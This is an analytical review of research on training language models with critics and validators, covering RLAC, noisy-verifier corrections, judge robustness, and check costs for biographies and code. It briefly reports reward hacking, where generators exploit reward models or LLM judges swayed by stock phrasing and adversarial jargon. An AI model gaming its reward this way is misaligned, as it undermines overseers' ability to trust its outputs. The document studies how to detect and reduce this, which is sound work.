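Wu and colleagues also trained a generator on random verdicts, using Qwen3-4B and eight-sentence biographies. Its FactScore was 0.607 after training, compared with 0.619 for the untrained model and 0.817 for one trained on real verdicts. Correct facts per biography barely changed, from 19.6 to 19.8, while incorrect ones rose from 12.1 to 12.8.

They conclude that noisy validation destabilises training and leaves the model worse than it was at the start. The drop of 0.012 is weak evidence for this, because the final scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 when they repeated the normal training three times. The experiment does show that the critic's proposals and the repeated DPO updates achieve nothing by themselves, and that the improvement of about 0.2 depends on the verdicts.

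The random verdicts in this condition, which Wu and colleagues call a "noisy validator", contain no information. Real validators, by contrast, are usually right, and when they are wrong, they tend to be wrong about the same things.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe validator errors with two rates. The false positive rate $\rho_0$ is the probability of accepting an incorrect output, and the false negative rate $\rho_1$ is the probability of rejecting a correct one. If $R^*$ is the true verdict and $\tilde{R}$ the one the validator returns, then

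$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

The factor in brackets is the average reward of correct outputs minus that of incorrect ones. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, correct outputs average 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.1, a difference of 0.7. For random verdicts the two rates add up to 1, so the difference is zero. RLAC's experiment with random verdicts is this extreme case, so we can learn little from it about a validator that is wrong 10% or 20% of the time.

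### Measuring and correcting validator errors

Both error rates can be high in practice. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language models used as judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of incorrect answers when these began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". Rule-based checkers for mathematics tend to make the opposite error, for instance rejecting 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. In one dataset, more than 38% of the answers that such a checker had marked wrong were right. (That is a share of the rejected answers and not $\rho_1$ itself. If the checker rejected half of all answers and made no mistakes among those it accepted, $\rho_1$ would be about 28%.)

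If the two rates are known, the reward can be adjusted for them. Cai and colleagues' *backward correction* replaces the verdict with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

With the rates from the example above, an accepted output gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct output, which the validator accepts 80% of the time, then averages 1, and an incorrect one averages 0. However, high error rates make the divisor small, which magnifies random variation.

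Their *forward correction* needs only $\rho_1$. It gives accepted outputs a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for correct outputs and −0.7 for incorrect ones, so training makes incorrect outputs less likely and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones. To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers.

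They tested this on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score across six benchmarks was 20.3 before training, 31.6 after training on the checker's verdicts, and 33.7 with the forward correction. Using the second opinions to overturn rejections, without the correction, gave 30.1, which was worse than using the checker alone. Using a language model as the only judge gave 27.0.

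Another of their experiments better imitates the systematic errors of a real validator. They made the false negative rate depend on the format of the answer, 5% for some formats and 45% for others, with a false positive rate of 20% throughout. The same answer always got the same verdict, so mistakes could not average out over repeated attempts. Training on these verdicts lowered the model's score from 20.3 to 17.6, even though the validator was right more often than not on every format. Training with the backward correction raised the score to 31.2, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9, although both corrections assume constant error rates.

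Neither correction would affect RLAC as Wu and colleagues run it, because DPO uses the verdicts only to sort outputs into better and worse. Replacing 1 and 0 with 1.29 and −0.14 doesn't change that sorting. Cai and colleagues had a similar problem with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, and solved it by inserting their corrected values after that step.

Training the critic can also change the validator's error rates, because the critic chooses which claims the validator checks. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary true claims but 30% of those that involve transliterated names, and that one true claim in ten involves such a name. A random sample of true claims would show a false negative rate of 3.9%. If the critic learned to target these names until they appeared in half of the true claims it picked, the rate among those claims would be 15.5%. Error rates therefore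 have to be measured on the critic's own proposals. In RLAC, the rejected claims are the critic's hits, so rechecking a random sample of hits in every round would show whether wrong rejections are becoming more common.

A system can also leave doubtful verdicts out of training altogether. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, point out that making an update smaller does not correct its direction. Their system accepts a verdict, sends it to a second validator, or discards it. They set the thresholds using examples with known answers, so that the share of harmful updates stays below a chosen limit with a stated level of confidence. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 8%, the system used 41% of the possible updates, and 7.0% of those were harmful. Picking the same number of updates at random would have made the harmful share 2.6 percentage points higher. The guarantee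 expires whenever the generator or the validator changes, and renewing it takes new examples with known answers. RLAC would need new examples every round, because its generator changes each time.

### Using code where possible

It is better to avoid errors than to correct for them, and one way to do so is to use code for checks that don't need a language model, such as comparing two dates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies this idea to questions about images. Each criterion is labeled according to whether code can check it. If it can, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a short program compares it with the correct one. A language model scores each remaining criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

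The division only works if the language model does no judging on the code path. The model could answer a criterion such as "the response correctly states that the man is wearing a red hat" with yes or no, and the program could compare that answer with "yes", but the model would still be deciding, so the researchers rule this out. They also hide the correct value from the extracting model, which might otherwise copy it, and hide the image from both models, which might otherwise work out the answer themselves and credit the response with it.

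They tested the scoring on ordinary responses and on 1,000 responses written to test whether it would give undeserved credit. Of these, 250 never gave a final answer, 250 were off topic, 250 were wrong but plausible, and 250 were adversarial, using tricks such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon. The table shows how often the scoring was right on ordinary responses and how often it gave undeserved credit to the others.

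| Scoring method | Right on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code where possible, correct values and images hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Images visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

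The four methods perform almost identically on ordinary responses, so a test that used only those would miss the differences. The gaps in the other columns are modest, but they matter because a generator in training will repeat whatever earns undeserved credit. Even the best version accepts 18% of the adversarial cases, so using code reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Training with the full method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training on final answers alone reached 76.4 to 77.4. The full method also used more detailed criteria and a different way of combining them, so these results do not isolate the benefit of the code.

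### A checker that does not see the response

FactScore's judge reads the claim together with the evidence, which may bias it toward accepting the claim. Min and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's mistakes as a judge were wrongly accepted claims. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by never showing the checker the claim. Its system answers questions from a set of documents, using one language model in three roles. The solver writes a response, and the proposer turns each claim in it into a question and an answer. The checker receives only the questions and the documents, answers each question several times, and keeps the majority answer. The reward is 0 if all of these answers match the solver's and −1 otherwise.

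For the *Thriller* example, the checker would get the question "In what year was *Thriller* released?" and a Wikipedia passage. It would answer 1982, and a program could compare that with the 1984 in the biography. The question has to be neutral, because one like "Which record did Jackson break with *Thriller* in 1984?" would include the wrong date and could lead the checker to accept it.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B mainly on claims that contain numbers. The share of its responses that were consistent with the documents rose from 55.2% to about 75%, averaged across the RAGTruth and FaithBench benchmarks. The whole system produced this gain, so it's unclear how much hiding the response contributed. Their all-or-nothing reward averaged 61.3 across seven tests, compared with 55.5 for a reward based on the share of wrong claims. This favours the kind of objective RLAC uses, at least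 for answers drawn from supplied documents.

Unlike RLAC, MARCH trains the checker too. On questions that require combining several documents, training the solver alone raised accuracy from 19.3% to 29.2%, and training both raised it to 35.7%. But the solver and checker are rewarded for agreeing, so they could learn to make the same mistakes. RLAC rules this out by keeping its validator fixed. RLAC's users could still adopt the neutral questions without training the model that answers them.

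### Tests to run before training

These tests need only the untrained models and some manual work:

- **Label a few hundred claims or programs by hand.** Calculate the false positive and false negative rates separately, and break them down by type of claim. Finding no false rejections among 100 true claims still leaves a rate of up to about 3% plausible.
- **Do the same for the critic's proposals.** Random claims can make the validator look more accurate than it will be on the claims the critic selects.
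- **Submit claims that the text does not make.** Include sentences with one changed year or an added detail, as well as obvious inventions, and count how many pass the entailment check.
- **Run two independent reference solutions on the same inputs.** Where they disagree, one of them is wrong, the problem is ambiguous, or the input is outside the permitted range.
- **Score deliberately bad outputs.** Try empty, evasive, off-topic and confidently wrong ones, and add phrases known to impress language models used as judges.
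- **Repeat the checks.** Submit the same claim twice and in different words to see whether the verdict changes, and measure the error rates again after the first few rounds of training.

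## Factual text: counting the checks against exhaustive checking

In Wu and colleagues' biography experiments, training with a critic gave slightly higher FactScores than exhaustive checking and used roughly a quarter to a seventh of the checks. But checks are only part of the resources required, and the experiments don't include the simplest way to reduce them, checking a few claims at random.

### Biography results

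Wu and colleagues took 170 people from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, 120 for training and 50 for testing. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write biographies of exactly four or eight sentences.

The table compares RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that combines ratings of several fixed qualities of a text. It shows averages per biography for the people in the test set, and the number of checks in the whole training run.

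| Model and length | Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, four sentences | Untrained | 10.07 | 6.43 | 0.610 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 10.66 | 3.48 | 0.754 | 214,911 |
| | ArmoRM | 14.54 | 8.69 | 0.626 | – |
| | RLAC | 10.54 | 3.04 | 0.776 | 57,600 |
| 4B, eight sentences | Untrained | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
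| | ArmoRM | 21.02 | 10.02 | 0.677 | – |
| | RLAC | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| 8B, four sentences | Untrained | 12.65 | 5.53 | 0.696 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 13.31 | 3.63 | 0.786 | 168,735 |
| | ArmoRM | 12.96 | 6.86 | 0.654 | – |
| | RLAC | 13.14 | 3.37 | 0.796 | 38,400 |
| 8B, eight sentences | Untrained | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| | ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
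| | RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC has the highest FactScore in all four settings, leading FactTune-FS by 0.010 to 0.042. The lead comes from making fewer errors, since in three of the four settings RLAC's biographies contain slightly fewer correct facts than FactTune-FS's.

RLAC is supposed to maximise the share of biographies with no errors, which none of these columns measures. That share is probably still small. If errors were independent, about 4% of the 8B model's eight-sentence biographies would have no errors after RLAC, and about 2% after FactTune-FS.

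ArmoRM did much worse, though not as badly as Wu and colleagues suggest. They call its training reward hacking because the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose without a matching gain in accuracy. That is fair for the four-sentence runs, where the smaller model put 23 facts into its four sentences instead of 17 and made more errors than before, and the larger model's FactScore fell. But the KL comparison comes from the 8B model with eight sentences, where ArmoRM raised the FactScore from 0.653 to 0.723 and removed three errors per biography without any checks.

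In one setting, the 4B model with eight sentences, Wu and colleagues ran each method three times with different random seeds. RLAC averaged 0.831 (standard deviation 0.016) and FactTune-FS averaged 0.793 (standard deviation 0.017). A t-test on these figures gives a p-value of around 0.05, so the difference is probably real but far from certain. In the other three settings, RLAC's lead was 0.022 or less, based on single runs. The difference in checks is much clearer, since RLAC used 70,667 on average against 402,781 for FactTune-FS.

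FactScore also supplied the verdicts that trained both methods, so part of their improvement could come from learning what FactScore's judge accepts. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk in their own experiments by training with their faster version of VeriScore and testing with the original. Tian and colleagues collected human ratings for FactTune-FS, but Wu and colleagues report none for the biographies.

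### Llama and medical texts

To see whether the results depended on Qwen3, Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-sentence experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as generator and critic. They report the outcome as curves, without final scores. RLAC raised FactScore with fewer checks than FactTune-FS needed, and at high KL divergence it raised the score much more than ArmoRM did.

They also tested a different subject by having the 4B model write eight sentences about common medical conditions, again with 120 topics from Wikipedia for training and 50 for testing.

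| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.0 | 3.38 | 0.909 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 34.2 | 1.99 | 0.945 | 524,329 |
| ArmoRM | 35.1 | 2.36 | 0.937 | – |
| RLAC | 35.2 | 1.67 | 0.955 | 76,800 |

RLAC halved the number of errors and used 6.8 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS. The lead of 0.010 again comes from a single run, and ArmoRM achieved most of the same improvement with no checks. The experiment is a useful test on a second subject, but it doesn't test a different kind of task, because the texts are still short encyclopedia entries checked against Wikipedia. FactScore also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong date of discovery.

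### Why checking more can score lower

In the largest experiment, FactTune-FS received almost six times as many verdicts as RLAC, yet its generator made more errors. Wu and colleagues point out that many of those verdicts repeat each other. Their example, a sentence about Aaron Kwok that mentions his versatile talent in music and film, can yield seven facts, six of which overlap.

Overlapping facts can reverse a preference. Suppose one biography contains this sentence, whose seven facts are all supported, and three other claims, two of them false. It scores 8 out of 10. Another biography says only that Kwok is a singer and an actor, which counts as two facts, and makes two other claims, one of them false. It scores 3 out of 4. FactTune-FS would rank the first biography higher, although it has twice as many errors.

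But this doesn't explain the lower test scores, because the test uses FactScore too. A generator that learned to write sentences full of safe, overlapping facts would score well on the test for the same reason as in training. Overlap could still hurt FactTune-FS by adding noise, if the model that splits the text treats similar sentences differently from one biography to the next. Wu and colleagues did not measure this noise or train FactTune-FS with the duplicates removed.

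Another possible cause is that FactTune-FS learns from very small differences. It ranks a biography with 26 correct facts out of 30 above one with 25, just as it would if the difference were ten. If the validator misjudges 5% of claims at random, its count for a biography of 30 claims has a standard deviation of about 1.2 facts, so a one-fact difference is weak evidence that one biography is more accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO using only pairs whose accuracy differed by more than 0.1 and whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Removing duplicates and near-ties from FactTune-FS's training data, and giving both methods the same number of rounds, would show whether exhaustive checking produces a worse training signal.

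### The checks in one round

RLAC uses 4,800 checks per round (120 people × 10 biographies × 4 proposals). Exhaustive checking uses about 36,000 (120 people × 10 biographies × 30 facts), since each eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts.

That is 7.5 times fewer checks per round, but only 5.7 times fewer in total for the 8B model, because RLAC took 16 rounds while FactTune-FS's 438,949 checks correspond to about 12. The table below gives the same calculation for the other settings. The rounds for FactTune-FS are estimates because the number of facts per text changes during training.

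| Setting | RLAC rounds | FactTune-FS rounds | Saving per round | Saving overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, four sentences | 12 | about 10.5 | 4.3× | 3.7× |
| 4B, eight sentences | 10 | about 9.5 | 7.5× | 7.1× |
| 8B, four sentences | 8 | about 8.3 | 4.3× | 4.4× |
| 8B, eight sentences | 16 | about 12.2 | 7.5× | 5.7× |
| 4B, medical | 16 | about 11.8 | 9.3× | 6.8× |

Wu and colleagues say that the saving grows with the length of the text. This must be true per round, because exhaustive checking has more facts to check while the critic still makes four proposals. It would stop being true if longer texts needed more proposals to catch their errors, which the experiments don't test.

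Wu and colleagues report that the 8B model reached a FactScore of 0.84 after 67,000 checks with RLAC and 368,000 with FactTune-FS. That took about 14 rounds with RLAC and about ten with FactTune-FS, so RLAC required generating and training on more biographies to reach the same accuracy.

Part of the delay may come from the start of training. RLAC's FactScore fell at first, from 0.653 to 0.641, which Wu and colleagues attribute to an untrained critic that proposed trivial errors or errors that weren't there. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

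### What the count leaves out

Both methods need work that the check totals don't include. In each round, RLAC's critic reads 1,200 biographies and writes 4,800 proposals, and the validator tests whether the cited sentence makes each claim. RLAC also trains a second model as large as the generator, which roughly doubles the memory for training and adds a second set of updates.

FactTune-FS has no critic, but it has to split every biography into facts. If the splitting takes one model call per sentence, as it does in VeriScore, a round of eight-sentence biographies needs 9,600 calls before any checking starts.

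With these calls included, RLAC needs up to 14,400 calls per round (4,800 proposals, 4,800 entailment tests and 4,800 lookups), and FactTune-FS needs about 45,600. The ratio between them falls from 7.5 to 3.2 per round, and to about 2.4 over the whole run of the 8B model. This count still treats all calls as taking the same amount of computation, but a lookup takes more because it involves a search and a judge that reads several passages.

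### When a critic pays for itself

Whether the critic saves money depends mainly on the price of a check. Let $v$ be that price, and define the other costs per biography as follows:

- $g$: writing the biography and training the generator on it, which both methods have to do
- $s$: splitting it into facts, for exhaustive checking
- $q$: one proposal from the critic, including the entailment test
- $t$: training the critic on its proposals

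With $m$ facts per biography, $N$ proposals, $R_E$ rounds of exhaustive checking and $R_C$ rounds with a critic, the critic is cheaper if

$$R_C\,\big[g + t + N(q + v)\big] \;<\; R_E\,\big[g + s + m v\big]$$

Solving for the price of a check gives the break-even point:

$$v \;>\; \frac{R_C\,(g + t + Nq) - R_E\,(g + s)}{R_E\, m - R_C\, N}$$

This requires $R_E\,m$ to be larger than $R_C\,N$. Otherwise the critic uses more checks in total, and raising the price per check makes it less attractive.

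For example, the eight-sentence experiment has $m = 30$, $N = 4$, $R_C = 16$ and $R_E = 12$. If it costs 0.1 cents to write a biography and train on it, another 0.1 cents to train the critic, 0.025 cents to make a proposal and 0.05 cents to split the text, the break-even price is about 0.01 cents per check. That is a tenth of the cost of writing a biography and training on it.

| Validator | Price per check | Exhaustive checking | Critic |
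|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge with a local copy of Wikipedia | 0.002 cents | $30 | $59 |
| Web search with a large judge | 0.1 cents | $454 | $134 |

With the cheap validator, the critic doubles the cost of the run, because running and training it costs more than the checks it avoids. With the expensive validator, the critic cuts the cost by more than two thirds. If a person did each check for a dollar, the total would be about $432,000 without the critic and $77,000 with it. At that price, the other costs are small by comparison, so the critic reduces the total cost by almost the same percentage as it reduces the number of checks.

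These prices are invented, so anyone planning such a run would need to measure their own. The break-even price also depends on the number of rounds, which is unknown before training. If RLAC needed 32 rounds instead of 16 in this example, the break-even price would rise from 0.01 to about 0.034 cents.

### Random spot checks

Instead of relying on a trained critic or checking every claim, the validator could check four claims picked at random from each biography. This would take the same number of checks as RLAC and would not need a second model. Wu and colleagues report no such experiment, so they show that four checks per biography are enough to train the generator, but not how much the critic's choice of claims contributes.

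Some of the answer can be calculated. If a share $e$ of all claims is wrong, and the picks are independent, $N$ random checks find at least one error with probability

$$1 - (1 - e)^N$$

The table applies this to the 8B model's eight-sentence biographies and the 4B model's medical texts, before and after training with RLAC.

| Texts | Share of wrong claims | Four random checks find an error | Random checks per error found |
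|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, start (12 of 34 facts) | 35% | 82% | 3 |
| Biographies, end (3 of 27 facts) | 11% | 37% | 9 |
| Medical, start | 9% | 32% | 11 |
| Medical, end | 5% | 17% | 22 |

Choosing checks well matters more as errors become rare. At the start of the biography training, random checks would expose most flawed texts, so even an excellent critic could add little. By the end, random checks would miss most flawed texts, and finding errors 82% of the time would take about 15 random checks per biography instead of four.

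The trained critic's hit rate late in training was about 40%. If that holds for these biographies, one of its proposals finds an error about as often as four random checks do between them at the final error rate. Its four proposals together would find one between 40% and 87% of the time, depending on how often they repeat each other. Wu and colleagues don't report how often that happens, so the critic's advantage over random checks could be anything from negligible to large.

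Random checks might also produce better training data than these percentages suggest, because DPO needs only a ranking of two texts. Suppose two biographies each contain 27 claims, and one has a single error while the other has five. The better one passes four random checks 86% of the time, and the worse one 44% of the time. When only one passes, it is the better one in 89% of cases. If the biographies have two and three errors instead, this falls to 63%. Random checks could therefore teach the generator to avoid its worst biographies, but would give a weak signal once all of them were fairly good.

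These calculations assume that errors are spread evenly. If most errors are in the biographies of a few obscure people, random checks find errors in fewer biographies overall, but find them more easily in those few.

A sensible design might start with random checks and let the critic choose what to check once errors become scarce. The early verdicts could also train the critic, including on claims it wouldn't have picked itself. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a comparison at 4,800 checks per round would take fairly few resources.

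### A critic before and after training

Wu and colleagues also print the untrained critic's proposal for the biography of Amina Wadud, in which the trained critic questioned the claim about the mosque. Several of the biography's eight sentences are vague, such as the one that calls her influential in interfaith dialogue. A more specific one describes her as a professor at the University of Durham.

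The untrained critic picked the opening sentence, which calls Wadud a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States, and its only stated reason was that she is not one. This is a poor use of a check, because readers would be least likely to doubt this claim and the critic gave no specific evidence against it.

The trained critic's objection, that the prayer took place in a church hall, must come from knowledge already in the model. Training may have taught the critic to use such knowledge when looking for errors. Or the critic may have learned only that claims about firsts and famous places are often false, and added a plausible reason afterwards. The number of checks is the same either way, but a critic that relies on patterns would fail sooner when the subject changes.

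One example can't show how typical this improvement is. It does show the limit of a single proposal, since neither critic's printed answer identifies the post at Durham as a possible error, though a lookup could easily settle it.

### Making exhaustive checking cheaper

Reusing earlier verdicts is one way to reduce the number of lookups in exhaustive checking, which would move the break-even point. FactTune-FS made 438,949 checks on biographies of 120 people, or more than 3,600 per person, so many of those claims must have been repeated. Reuse would help exhaustive checking more than it would help a critic that keeps looking for new errors. The system would have to recognise the same claim in different words without confusing it with a similar one, which is difficult.

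Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, go further and do all the lookups before training begins. Their method, KLCF, has these steps:

1. The untrained model answers each question eight times.
2. A language model extracts the claims, and a second one compares each with ten passages from a local copy of Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist of what a good answer could contain.
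4. The supported and refuted claims together train a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking it up.
5. During training, the generator earns rewards for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the reward model considers true.

Scoring an answer this way required no searches and took 2.0 seconds when the calls ran in parallel. FactScore required 52 searches and took 10.6 seconds. Computing the rewards for one training step took 127 seconds instead of 1,056. (Li and colleagues call this a 5.4-fold reduction, but the two times differ by a factor of 8.3.) The preparation took 20 hours, about as much time as the faster reward computation saves over 78 training steps. Later runs can reuse the checklists and reward model.

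The checklist also accounts for omissions, which FactScore doesn't measure. Training Qwen2.5-14B on FactScore alone raised its accuracy on a benchmark of long Wikipedia-based answers from 0.435 to 0.473, but lowered its recall, which measures how many relevant facts the answers include, from 0.661 to 0.532. KLCF raised accuracy to 0.552 and recall to 0.681. On a model that had already learned from another model's answers, training on FactScore alone gave a higher FactScore than KLCF (57.6% against 55.7%), but again much lower recall.

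KLCF gives up the main protection of a live validator, which lets a critic catch new kinds of error as training continues. KLCF's reward model stays fixed, so the generator can learn to exploit it, and the checklist contains only facts that the untrained model already produced. When Li and colleagues used the reward model alone, FactScore rose to 69.6%, but recall on the same benchmark fell to 0.369 because the generator had learned to say less. There is no direct comparison between the two approaches.

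Another option is to keep all the lookups and run them faster, as Chen and colleagues did with their parallel version of VeriScore. They combined it with a reward designed to prevent short and irrelevant answers. For an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term measures accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third is 1 if a language model prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ balance the three terms. With accuracy alone, an answer with five correct claims out of five would score 0.83, higher than the 0.77 for an answer with 20 out of 25. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.05 reverses this order.

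Across six benchmarks, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while its answers contained 23% more supported facts. Training with a critic on texts of any length, rather than with RLAC's fixed number of sentences, would require a similar reward term for detail.

Results with this kind of reward vary between models. *Only Say What You Know* reports results for several models trained with reinforcement learning on VeriScore, using a score that combines accuracy and the number of supported claims. On biographies, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.2 to 55.0, but Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 39.9 to 40.0, and Qwen3-4B fell from 35.3 to 32.0. These numbers are not comparable with the FactScores above, but they suggest that FactTune-FS, which clearly improved both Qwen3 models, was not an especially weak baseline for RLAC.

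The method proposed in the same paper needs VeriScore only to prepare its training data. The model learns to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. This raised the biography scores of the two Qwen3 models to 39.1 and 49.7. As with KLCF, the verdicts describe what the model knew before training.

### Checking a random fraction

The theory behind random checks is firmer when the aim is to monitor a model instead of training it. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider an organisation, such as a hospital, that runs its own model and wants to keep the error rate among its released answers below a fixed limit, such as 5%. Their system releases an answer only if the model is confident enough. It lowers the required confidence only when past verdicts provide strong statistical evidence that this is safe.

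Normally the system checks every answer, including those it holds back. To make fewer checks per answer, a variant checks each one with probability $\pi$ and multiplies the result by $1/\pi$ to make up for the unchecked answers. Khosravi and Huo prove that the guarantee still holds, and that the upper bound on the expected wait before the system accepts a confidence level grows by a factor of at most $1/\pi$. If the system checks one answer in four, the bound becomes at most four times as long. The system therefore makes about the same number of checks before a decision, but spreads them over more answers.

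The proof requires a validator that is deterministic and correct by definition, such as a rule about dosages. It doesn't cover a language model that judges biographies, and it doesn't address how well a generator would learn from such checks.

The weighting also applies to a single biography, but a few random checks give a noisy estimate. Suppose a text has 27 claims, three of them wrong, and the validator checks four at random. Multiplying the number of errors found by 27/4 gives three on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. This estimate is nearly useless for one text, but averaging over thousands of texts makes it accurate.

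Random checks are a good addition to a trained critic because the critic's hit rate doesn't show how accurate the generator is. The critic picks suspicious claims, so its hit rate could stay at 40% whether the true error rate fell from 35% to 11% or didn't fall at all. When the error rate is near 11%, checking 200 random claims in every round would measure it with a standard error of about two percentage points. In the biography experiment, this would have increased the number of checks by only 4%.

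## Code: finding failures when the tests cannot be listed

Running a program on one test takes a fraction of a second and needs no web search, so a critic can't save much money on code. Each check is so cheap that, under the break-even calculation for biographies, it would be better to run every available test.

No list of tests is complete, and a faulty program can be right on nearly all possible inputs. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests would find it only about 10% of the time, so the faulty program would usually pass them all. A critic that reads the program may notice a bug that the tests missed and write an input that triggers it.

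This also makes the critic harder to evaluate. We can check every claim in a biography and count the errors the critic missed, but for a program we can only compare the critic with a longer list of tests, which may miss the same bugs.

### RLAC's results with 2,000 problems

Wu and colleagues trained the Base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and compared RLAC with two versions of AceCoder. AceCoder-Rule rewards each program based on its results on the tests that come with the problem. AceCoder-RM uses a reward model trained on about 300,000 preference pairs. Both AceCoder versions used about 22,000 problems, while RLAC used 2,000 picked at random from the same set.

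The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The Plus versions of HumanEval and MBPP have stricter tests. In BigCodeBench, the model writes programs that call many libraries, either by completing a documented function (Complete) or from a plain-language request (Instruct).

| Benchmark | Base, untrained | Base, AceCoder-Rule | Base, RLAC | Instruct, untrained | Instruct, AceCoder-Rule | Instruct, RLAC |
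|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| HumanEval Plus | 79.3 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| MBPP | 80.4 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| MBPP Plus | 69.3 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| BigCodeBench Complete, full | 45.8 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| BigCodeBench Complete, hard | 16.2 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
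| BigCodeBench Instruct, full | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.1 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| BigCodeBench Instruct, hard | 14.2 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.7 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 34.2 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| Average | 50.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

RLAC has the highest average for both models, but it leads AceCoder-Rule by only 0.9 and 0.7 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 91.5 to 93.3 means the model solved three more. On BigCodeBench Instruct, AceCoder-Rule did better than RLAC in three of the four comparisons and tied the fourth. RLAC did not change the Base model's LiveCodeBench score.

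Trained with AceCoder-RM, the Base model averaged 49.1, below its untrained score, and the Instruct model averaged 55.3. Wu and colleagues attribute the Instruct model's drop on HumanEval, from 91.5 to 89.0, to reward hacking. But that drop is four problems, and the same model had the best MBPP score (86.0), so the evidence of reward hacking is stronger for the Base model.

Wu and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds only for biographies. The closest thing to a repeat for code is the run with GPT-4o's reference solutions. Its average was only 0.1 points lower, which suggests that the average is fairly stable. Individual scores are less stable, since this run got 92.1 on HumanEval, the same as RLAC with a fixed critic.

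AceCoder-Rule executed about 7.86 million tests during training, 41 times as many as RLAC's 192,000, mostly because it trained on more problems. It also ran about 357 tests per problem, 3.7 times as many as RLAC's 96. Wu and colleagues give the totals only for completeness, because running a test takes so little compute. Generating RLAC's 192,000 proposed tests with a 7-billion-parameter critic probably took far more computing time than running them.

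The smaller training set is more interesting, because problems with good tests are scarce. But Wu and colleagues don't report how AceCoder-Rule does when trained on the same 2,000 problems. If it did about as well as with 22,000, we couldn't credit the critic for RLAC needing fewer problems.

### The canvas example

Wu and colleagues give one example of what the critic learned. The task is to write a function that fills, clears or resizes a drawing canvas, which is a grid where 1 is a filled pixel and 0 is an empty one. Resizing includes "filling the new area with empty pixels".

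The generator's program handles filling and clearing correctly. To resize, it returns a grid of zeros with the new dimensions. It never copies the old picture, so resizing erases it.

| | Canvas before | New size | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic's test | No pixels | 2 × 2 | Four zeros | Four zeros |
| Trained critic's test | 2 × 2, all filled | 3 × 3 | The four filled pixels in one corner, zeros elsewhere | Nine zeros |

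The untrained critic's test can't expose the bug because it uses an empty canvas, which has no picture to lose. The test needs a canvas with a filled pixel that should survive the resizing. The untrained critic had listed boundary cases, such as an empty canvas and negative dimensions, that would apply to almost any program of this kind. The trained critic identified the missing copy in its explanation and based its test on that.

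The example is weaker evidence that finding this bug requires a critic. If a script enlarged 2 × 2 canvases of random pixels, fifteen out of sixteen would contain a filled pixel and expose the fault. A critic would be more valuable for a bug that appears only with an unusual combination of inputs.

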